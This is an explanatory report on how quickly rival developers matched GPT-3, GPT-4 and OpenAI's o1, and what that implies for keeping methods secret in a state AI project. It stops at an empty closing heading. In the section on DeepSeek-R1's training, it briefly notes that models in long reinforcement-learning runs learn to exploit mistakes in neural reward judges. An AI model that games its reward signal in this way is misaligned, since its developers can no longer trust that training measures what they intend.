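# How long rival developers take to match frontier AI models, and what this implies for secret methods in a state AI project

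## What a replication lag measures, and how it differs from the life of a secret

A replication lag is the time between one AI developer reaching a level of capability and another matching it. Most recent advances in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, and rivals, many of them Chinese, have usually followed within months. Analysts can measure these lags because the release dates of both models are public. The quantity that matters for a policy of secrecy is how long the method behind an advance stays with the organisation that found it. This is much harder to observe, and release dates give only indirect evidence about it.

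Some people want governments to run the most advanced AI research in secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for tight secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead of Chinese ones by default, and thought their secrets, if they could defend them, might be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thought they would need government help to defend them against a determined foreign state. He also argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. His case assumes that discoveries would stay exclusive long enough to matter. If rivals would find the same things within a few months anyway, a state project would take on the burdens of secrecy for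 little benefit.

### Models, compute and know-how

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has shown at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from the frontier now. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well, and the finished model is a large file of these weights. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai make many of the strongest open-weight models. These companies release the weights but still keep some of their training choices secret, including the mix of data they use.

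Compute is the amount of calculation available for training models, running experiments and serving users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 6 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 therefore took little more than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, yet it scores 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart on the index.

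Better data explains part of that difference, and algorithmic insights explain much of the rest. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, defines these insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include the transformer, the network design under nearly all current language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. The definition excludes weights because someone who steals a weight file can run that one model at once, while someone who learns a training method has nothing to run yet but can apply the method to every model they train afterwards.

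Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the relation between compute and know-how as

*p = f(b)*

where *b* is the compute budget in operations, *p* is the performance of the resulting model and *f* stands for algorithmic efficiency. A new insight improves *f*, so that the same budget yields a better model.

In distillation, a developer collects many answers from someone else's stronger model and trains its own model on them. (Specialists also use the word in a narrower sense.) The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities, and its developer doesn't need to know how they were produced.

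### From first result to published method

An advance involves several events, and outsiders can see the dates of only some of them. First, a developer gets a method to work internally. It then trains a full-size model with the method and releases that model, perhaps after months of testing. Later, a rival releases a model that is as good. Someone may also publish the method, either before or after the rival catches up. The table gives a hypothetical example.

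| Month | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer A's new method first works in experiments | No |
| 6 | A finishes training a large model with it | No |
| 10 | A releases the model without explaining the method | Yes |
| 12 | Rival B gets its own version of the method working | No |
| 16 | B releases a model that equals A's | Yes |
| 24 | A publishes the method | Yes |

The *hidden period* is the time between a developer reaching a result internally and announcing it publicly. Here it is ten months if counted from the working method, or four if counted from the finished model. Estimates for real models also use different starting points. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris counts about seven months for GPT-4 from the end of its main training run, but ten for OpenAI's o1 from the earliest reports of the project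 behind it.

The *forward lag* is the time from a landmark model's public release to the first rival release that equals it. Here that is six months, from month 10 to month 16. The *backward lag* is how long before a given rival release a frontier model first reached the same score. For B's model in month 16 it is also six months, because the same two releases define both lags. But suppose B had also released a weaker model in month 11, level with one A had released in month 3. The weaker model's backward lag would be eight months, and in month 11 nobody could yet have known the forward lag for A's newest model.

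Most published estimates look backward because a lag can't be measured until a rival has caught up. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, measures the time between a closed model crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model doing so. DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds about 4.3 months after o1-preview, an early version of o1, had crossed them in September 2024. A backward-looking analysis would date that gap to January 2025, when it closed, while a forward-looking one would date it to September 2024, when it opened. The forward-looking question, how long today's best model will stay unmatched, is often more interesting, but it can't be answered until a rival matches that model. An average that leaves out the gaps still open will tend to be too short.

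The *secret lifetime* runs from the day a method first works inside one organisation until a rival can use the same method or an equally good one. In the invented case, it runs from month 0 to month 12, which is twice the forward lag. No outsider could have dated its start or end at the time. It includes A's ten hidden months, which the forward lag leaves out. It excludes the four months B spent training and releasing its model, which the forward lag counts even though B already had the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's innovation would still need a new training run of perhaps three months.

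So a forward lag is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the life of a secret. If one of A's researchers had moved to B in month 1 and explained everything, the secret might have lasted only a few weeks. Something similar seems to have happened with the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. According to Shlegeris, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before Google's DeepMind published them, so counting from publication would date the rivals' knowledge too late.

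A secret can end without a leak. Ben Cottier, in *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, uses the term *multiple discovery* for two groups arriving independently at the same idea, probably with help from the same earlier work. A method can also lose its value because something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss both under an insight's "shelf life", and think some insights give an advantage for only weeks while others might stay valuable for years. They also distinguish insights by how much an outsider can infer from a product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's behaviour, while the idea of a reasoning model, one trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers, becomes obvious as soon as people can use one.

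That last point limits how far the public record applies to a secret programme. In the invented case, B may have begun its work only because A's release in month 10 showed that something new was possible. A government project that released nothing would give no such signal. It would also have no forward lag, since there would be no release to count from, but its methods would still have a secret lifetime.

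### What counts as a match

Each of these lags depends on what counts as "equal". Most estimates use benchmark scores, and the rule for comparing those scores affects the result. Epoch AI calculated its average lag for open-weight models using every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the latest date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch repeated the comparison on many resampled versions of the data and counted the open-weight model as equal if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months. With the same models and release dates, the lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher.

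Equal scores may also hide unequal usefulness. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading closed American ones do, though he considers their models strong. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, which Axios took as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Amodei's estimate and the benchmark results can both be right, because the benchmarks covered other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven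 months, inside Amodei's range.

A stricter standard is to reproduce the same model in the same way. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Both figures are fair measures of the time it took to match GPT-3, but the shorter one is more relevant to competition, because few developers have reason to copy an old model exactly when they could build a better one.

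### Matching a result without knowing the method

In the formula *p = f(b)*, a rival without the improved *f* can still reach the same *p* with a larger *b*. It can also find a different method that works about as well. In that case the secret has lost its value even if the original method never leaks, which is why the definition of secret lifetime includes an equally good method.

Distillation makes benchmark scores an even less reliable guide to a developer's methods. DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In Epoch AI's comparison, one with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 49.1% against R1's 71.5%. Judged by MATH alone, the small model had nearly caught up with R1. Neither score shows whether a developer that trained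 such a model could have built R1. Shlegeris argues that because open-weight developers have probably relied on a good deal of distillation, the gap in capability understates how far behind they are in algorithms. A developer can therefore be only a short time behind on benchmarks without having discovered the leader's secret methods.

### Knowing the method without being able to use it

A rival can also obtain a secret and be unable to use it. A stolen training recipe is worth little to someone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, although the thief might sell it to someone better equipped. Developers' resources differ widely. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Finding out which ideas work also takes compute.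 *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of techniques for spreading work across many chips, which nobody can test without many chips.

Some methods are also worth more to those who have more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without various innovations to measure how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half, and their value did not grow with scale. But the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, an older network design, to reach a modest level of performance, and about 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. When they extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023, two changes whose value grows with scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain,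 measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since their largest models had about 29 million parameters. If it holds, a rival with a tenth of the compute that learned of another innovation like the transformer would also get a smaller multiplier from it.

This does not apply to every method. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) attributes a large portion of the gains in language models to innovations that help even on very limited hardware, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's central calculations. Gundlach and colleagues disagree with it about how much such innovations have contributed in total, but both find that some methods help at any scale and others mainly at a large one. If a method like FlashAttention leaked, it would help a poor rival almost immediately. If a method that helps mainly at large scale leaked, it could be years before that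 rival had the chips to use it well, while a rich competitor would need only the time to train a new model.

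## GPT-3 and GPT-4: how long rivals took to match larger models built on known methods

The best open-weight models took more than a year to match either GPT-3 (May 2020) or GPT-4 (March 2023), but in 2026 they have trailed the frontier by only about four months on Epoch AI's index. Comparing the two older cases is still useful because OpenAI built both models largely by scaling up a known design, but published how it had trained GPT-3 and withheld almost everything about GPT-4. If that secrecy did much to hold rivals back, they should have needed longer to match GPT-4 than GPT-3.

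### GPT-3: a published recipe that few could afford

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities draws on case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, and exchanges with about 30 experts. Cottier counted a model as a replication of GPT-3 only if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of GPT-3 on the same benchmarks. He also used a looser category, "GPT-3-like", which he defines in the accompanying database as a dense language model (one that uses all its parameters on every word) trained with compute comparable to GPT-3's or greater.

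By the looser standard, followers began to appear in May 2021, a year after GPT-3. The large models of that year included HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean internet company Naver, and Yuan 1.0, from the Chinese server maker Inspur. Both companies trained mainly on text in their own languages, so English benchmarks can't show whether their models matched GPT-3. A compute threshold is easier to apply, but it measures the scale of training rather than the quality of the model.

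DeepMind was faster, with a lag of seven months for Gopher, measured to December 2020, when DeepMind says it finished the model. Outsiders couldn't have known this at the time, because DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021. Counting from public announcements would give a lag of 18 months. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months earlier than it did, and that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months.

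Meta's OPT-175B came 23 months after GPT-3 and only just qualified as a replication, because its accuracy across 14 shared benchmarks was about 2% below GPT-3's. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried earlier with a 20-billion-parameter model and fallen short. Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers it approved. As late as November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately.

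OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and training settings, so ignorance of the method can't explain most of this delay. Cottier found that the main obstacle was compute, followed by engineering skill. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on compute for GPT-3's final training run and about $49 million for the whole project, including failed and preliminary runs. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on its final run and $6 million on its whole project. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, account for part of the drop, and published techniques and free software also made the job easier. Meta's 23-month delay therefore partly reflects the falling cost of training.

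A larger budget also reduced the skill a developer needed. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $10 million to spend on compute could afford some failed runs and needed only about four people with two years' combined experience of training models of at least a billion parameters. With $2 million, it would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. No state laboratory had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model alone by 2022, and Cottier was 85% confident that the only developers that had built one were companies with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, working alone or with academic or state partners.

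Google and DeepMind don't fit this explanation, because they already had the compute, data and engineers. In Cottier's account, they didn't know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably further scaling would pay off. They learned this from OpenAI's publication and went on to build Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up its followers, ahead of sponsored compute and free training software.

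Cottier also guessed that if OpenAI had kept quiet, someone else would have taken about six months to build a model as capable or find the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Adding the four months for which OpenAI held back the paper gives a secret lifetime of roughly ten months. Cottier warns that many of the study's conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. But the guess is a direct estimate of how long a secret would last, unlike the release dates.

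Cottier estimated that publishing all of a model's training settings saves a follower about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. The lack of free training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. A major insight could help much more. The Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, cut the cost of reaching GPT-3's level to about a third.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

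Cottier expected the leading developers to publish less, and OpenAI soon did. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both techniques were public. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI disclosed nothing further about the model's size or architecture, its hardware and compute, or how it had assembled the data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that competition was the main reason, because the company did not want rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly (*With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, 2023).

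The report did contain one encouraging result for rivals. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final performance from much smaller models, using the formula

*L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c*

where *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *C* is training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the small models. Since *b* is negative, the error falls as compute grows, towards a floor of *c*. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the prediction was accurate. Rivals could take from this that larger runs were still paying off in a regular way. They did not learn how OpenAI had built the training system that made the results so regular, which it called a large focus of the project.

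OpenAI's researchers also told Kahn that GPT-4 was more accurate partly because of its size and the amount of training data. They said they had fine-tuned it for about six months after the main training run, partly with feedback from ChatGPT's users and with conversations GPT-4 had generated. Rivals could also train on user feedback, but none had a chatbot with as many users.

### When rivals caught up with GPT-4

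On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, while the best earlier language model from another developer scored 70.7%. Rivals took about a year to close that gap. The table uses scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the original GPT-4 has 125.8 points, and measures time from GPT-4's release on March 14, 2023. If the date of a match depends on how a match is defined, the table gives two dates. One treats scores within one point as equal, as Epoch AI does when it compares American and Chinese models, and the other requires a score higher than GPT-4's.

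| Who matched GPT-4 | Model and release date | Lag | Test and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rival | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 4, 2024 | Just under 12 months | ECI, higher score (126.6) |
| Chinese developer | DeepSeek-V2, May 7, 2024 | 14 months | ECI, within one point (125.5) |
| Chinese developer | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, September 19, 2024 | 18 months | ECI, higher score (129.3) |
| Open-weight model | DeepSeek-V2, May 7, 2024 | 14 months | ECI, within one point (125.5) |
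| Open-weight model | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 23, 2024 | 16 months | ECI, higher score (127.8) |

Google may have matched GPT-4 before Anthropic did. It announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4, and opened it to subscribers in February 2024. Google reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU when it sampled 32 worked answers to each question, but 83.7% with the five-example method used for GPT-4's 86.4%. Google also announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, which scores 132.3 on the ECI, though the versions Epoch lists came out in May and September. Depending on which of these counts, the first American match came between nine months and a year after GPT-4.

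The index is uncertain for models this old. Epoch's range for GPT-4 is 118.6 to 130.4, and the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 scores only 121.7. If a score within one point of that version's counts as a match, Anthropic's Claude Instant would have matched GPT-4 in August 2023. That is hard to believe, because Claude Instant was Anthropic's cheaper model, and the index places it above Claude 2, its flagship at the time.

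Other tests give similar dates for when an open-weight model matched GPT-4. Epoch AI's 2024 report on open models, which Cottier led, used benchmark results and training compute for hundreds of models released since 2018. According to TIME, it found that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4 and that the best open models were generally about a year behind. The researcher Andy Matuschak's note *LLaMa* gives the same 16 months, based on MMLU, grade-school mathematics and HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Llama 3.1 405B also took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the WeirdML benchmark, and that Claude 3 Opus scored well above GPT-4.

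A single benchmark can mislead badly, though. Matuschak noted that even the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, by 72.6% to 67.0%. Yet that model is more than 10 points behind GPT-4 on the ECI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the lags in Epoch's 2024 report at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

Interactive tasks were harder for open models. *clembench-2024* (2024) tested models on language games played in conversation. In May 2024 Meta's Llama 3 70B, then the best open-weight model on the test, scored 35, against 51 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The gap between the best closed and best open models had still more than halved in eleven months, from 55 points to 25. This was entirely due to progress in open models, as closed models had not improved as a group.

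DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 11 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, so it marks a later stage of catching up than matching GPT-4, though it is often described as the model with which China caught up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index, built around harder tests, and places DeepSeek-V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which was released 9.8 months earlier. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B had already passed Claude 3 Opus in July 2024, less than five months after Opus was released.

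### Secrecy or the cost of a larger run

Rivals took no longer to match GPT-4 than they had taken to match GPT-3. The first publicly known matches came about a year after each model's release, and open-weight models matched GPT-4 after 14 to 16 months, compared with 23 or more for GPT-3. This suggests that OpenAI gained little time by withholding GPT-4's details. The comparison is loose, however, because ChatGPT's success had drawn far more money into the field by 2023. Rivals might have matched GPT-4 even sooner if OpenAI had published everything.

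Much of Google's and Anthropic's lag in matching GPT-4 would have remained even if OpenAI had kept no secrets, because the work itself takes time. With a three-month training run and fine-tuning at OpenAI's pace, even a rival that knew every detail on release day would have needed about nine months, not counting time to buy chips or prepare data. Google and Anthropic took between nine months and a year. Missing knowledge may have delayed them by more than the few months' difference, though, because they could have started before March 2023. Kahn notes that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 had been widely known for at least a year.

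Compute can also explain much of the gap between GPT-4 and its weaker contemporaries. The Llama 3.1 models allow a rough check because Meta trained them in broadly the same way at different sizes. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest used 32 times as much compute as the smallest and scores 12.6 points higher on the ECI. GPT-4 used 26 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, Meta's best model in the summer of 2023, and scores 12.2 points higher. OpenAI could have produced a gap of that size without a secret advantage in method. Compute clearly mattered, although the scores are so uncertain that the close agreement is partly luck.

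More compute did not always produce a better model, however. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B in September 2023. It used nearly five times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, yet it scores 2 points lower on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3, released fifteen months later, used slightly less compute than Falcon-180B and scores 25 points higher. Falcon-180B's score is uncertain, with a range of 102 to 128, but even the top of that range is well below DeepSeek-V3's score. Choices about data, architecture and training must explain most of the difference between the two models, and these are the choices that OpenAI had kept secret.

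The details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 probably mattered, especially to developers with money but little experience. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Google had trained very large models, so both could fill in much of what the GPT-4 report left out. Newcomers had to work out these details by trial and error or wait for others to publish them. Cottier's low estimates for the value of training settings and code don't contradict this, because they come from a time when the main insights were already public.

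OpenAI's advantage in method seems to have run out by May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4's score with about a twentieth of the compute. DeepSeek-V2 used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network works on each word. Google had described a language model of that kind in 2021. DeepSeek's methods or data must therefore have been at least as good overall as those OpenAI used for GPT-4, unless much of the score came from distillation or from training aimed at benchmarks. If neither explains much of the score, whatever OpenAI withheld in March 2023 had lost most of its competitive value within 14 months of GPT-4's release, plus the months OpenAI had the model before releasing it.

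## OpenAI's o1: a secret method matched within months

GPT-4's lead came partly from its size, so it is weak evidence about how long a secret method keeps a developer ahead. OpenAI's o1 is better evidence, because most of its gain over earlier models seems to have come from a new training method that OpenAI kept secret. DeepSeek released a model with similar results 130 days after the first public version of o1, and explained how it had trained the model.

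### What OpenAI revealed and what it withheld

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. Before answering, these models write a long chain of thought, in which they can break a problem into steps, correct mistakes and switch approaches. The gains over OpenAI's GPT-4o were largest on tasks where answers are clearly right or wrong. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems at the first attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, then unreleased, solved 74.4%. But on some ordinary writing tasks, human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

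OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes the training only in general terms. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to make good use of its chain of thought. Results kept improving with more of this training and with more thinking time per question. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the model's attempts.

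OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary written by the model. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation. A rival that collected the raw text in bulk could have trained its own model on it. But OpenAI published several examples in the announcement, so anyone could see what this kind of reasoning looked like.

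Much of the groundwork was already public. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when a prompt asks them to think step by step, and *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) described o1 on launch day as an extension of that technique. In 2023 OpenAI had published work on reward models that grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Several groups had also studied test-time compute, which means using more computation on each question to get better results from a finished model, for example by taking a majority vote over many answers. Before the launch, leaks had also described a reasoning project at OpenAI under the names Q* and Strawberry. Rivals therefore knew the general idea of a reasoning model, but not which of several published approaches worked at scale or how to make it work.

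### The models that followed

At least five developers released reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview.

| Model | Developer | Release | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 69 days |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba (Qwen team) | Late November 2024 | About 11 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | About 14 weeks |
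| Spark Deep Reasoning X1 | iFlytek | January 15, 2025 | 125 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 20, 2025 | 130 days |

DeepSeek (2024) advertised its November preview as matching o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores in *Reasoning Revealed* put it ahead on both (52.5% to 44.6% on AIME and 91.6% to 85.5% on MATH), but behind on graduate-level science, a set of realistic coding tasks and logic puzzles. In *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a user who had tried both models found them equally good at high-school contest mathematics, but thought DeepSeek's was worse than even the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

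DeepSeek built the preview on a smaller base model than its best one at the time, which may explain some of these weaknesses. The preview is still more informative than R1 about how long the method stayed secret, because it shows that DeepSeek had a working version by November 20 at the latest.

Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, also trained with reinforcement learning, came out on the same day as R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on MATH. Neither company could have copied the other's finished model, so R1 was not a lucky discovery by one laboratory.

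Some rivals probably had stronger models than they had released. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying he thinks it is safe to assume that almost every leading developer had an internal model at o1's level by late January 2025. If so, rivals matched o1 sooner than their release dates suggest.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

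DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had trained to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked examples next. DeepSeek skipped this step at first and went straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. It did so because human solutions might keep the model from finding better ways to reason, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's account, published in *Nature*.

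DeepSeek chose problems that a program could mark. In mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model could earn a separate reward for placing its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. It also left out mathematical proofs, which a simple program could not mark reliably.

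The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and the algorithm gives each one an "advantage":

*A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation*

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's 16 rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training then adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Two other terms in the formula limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from an earlier version of itself. When all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns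 nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The standard alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict, partway through an answer, how well it will turn out. This takes a lot of memory and compute. It also works poorly for long reasoning, since the model may later discard what it has written so far. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the same account, describes a test on a small model in which PPO did much worse than GRPO at PPO's usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO made training easier and reduced the memory and compute it needed, but other algorithms could also work. GRPO wasn't new either, since DeepSeek had published it in early 2024, months before o1.

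The first result was R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took a majority vote over several answers. Its answers also grew longer without any instruction to that effect. It began to check its work and go back on mistakes, and late in training it suddenly used the word "wait" far more often. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek fixed these problems in four further stages:

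1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It made these from R1-Zero's correct answers, with help from human annotators and DeepSeek-V3.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many more problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It combined them with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
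4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, and added rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. These rewards came from neural networks that the model could learn to fool, so DeepSeek kept this part short.

The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first of these stages but recovered to 79.8% by the end, two points above R1-Zero's. On Arena-Hard, which tests answers to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the core of the method, therefore supplied nearly all of the ability in contest mathematics, and the later stages turned R1-Zero into a product that people would want to use.

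Once DeepSeek knew what to do, training took less than twelve days. The main run for R1-Zero lasted about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took about another 80 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, not counting earlier experiments on smaller models. The base model had cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Unlike with GPT-4, a rival with a strong base model and the right method could have matched o1 within weeks. DeepSeek must have spent most of the 130 days finding the method, preparing data, testing, and perhaps waiting for the base model, since DeepSeek-V3 came out only in late December.

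### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated December 17, 2024. It used the scores OpenAI had reported because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China.

| Test | o1-preview (September 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH, competition problems | 85.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
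| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | – | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA, factual knowledge | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and short programming problems, where answers are easiest to check automatically. It was well behind in factual knowledge, which depends more on the base model than on reasoning. On graduate-level science it scored below even o1-preview, though by less than two points, and the two companies ran their tests separately.

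DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, where it solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average, compared with 12.0 for o1. Those problems did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1, so contamination doesn't explain the mathematics results. People who used both models tended to rank R1 slightly lower. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it "a notch below o1", and the policy analyst Dean Ball found it much worse for questions of law and policy. But on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the ranking adjusted for style four days after its release.

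R1 took less compute to train than o1, but the difference is weak evidence about the reasoning method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, though the o1 figure is speculative. It assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added comparatively little. On that assumption, nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from the base models. DeepSeek's reasoning stage used only about a twentieth as much compute as its base model, so even a large cut in that stage would barely have changed the total.

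### Two weeks, ten weeks or eight months

The shortest estimate of the lag comes from a rumour. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* repeats a word-of-mouth claim, which it calls believable, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. It's unclear whether "reimplemented" means equalling o1 or only getting a small model to improve with more reasoning, which would be much easier. Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is right, Anthropic took about ten times as long to release a reasoning model as it did to get the method working.

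DeepSeek's preview came ten weeks after o1-preview, and R1 came 130 days after it, or a little over four months. R1's results were closer to those of the full o1, and it followed the December version of that model by only 34 days. But OpenAI had already published strong scores for the full o1 in September, so it clearly had such a model by then, and the 34-day gap is short mostly because OpenAI delayed the release.

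One composite benchmark score gives a much longer lag of 8.5 months. But a composite covers many abilities, and R1 was strong mainly in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek could therefore have learned the method by November and spent the following months applying it more widely and improving the base model.

### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

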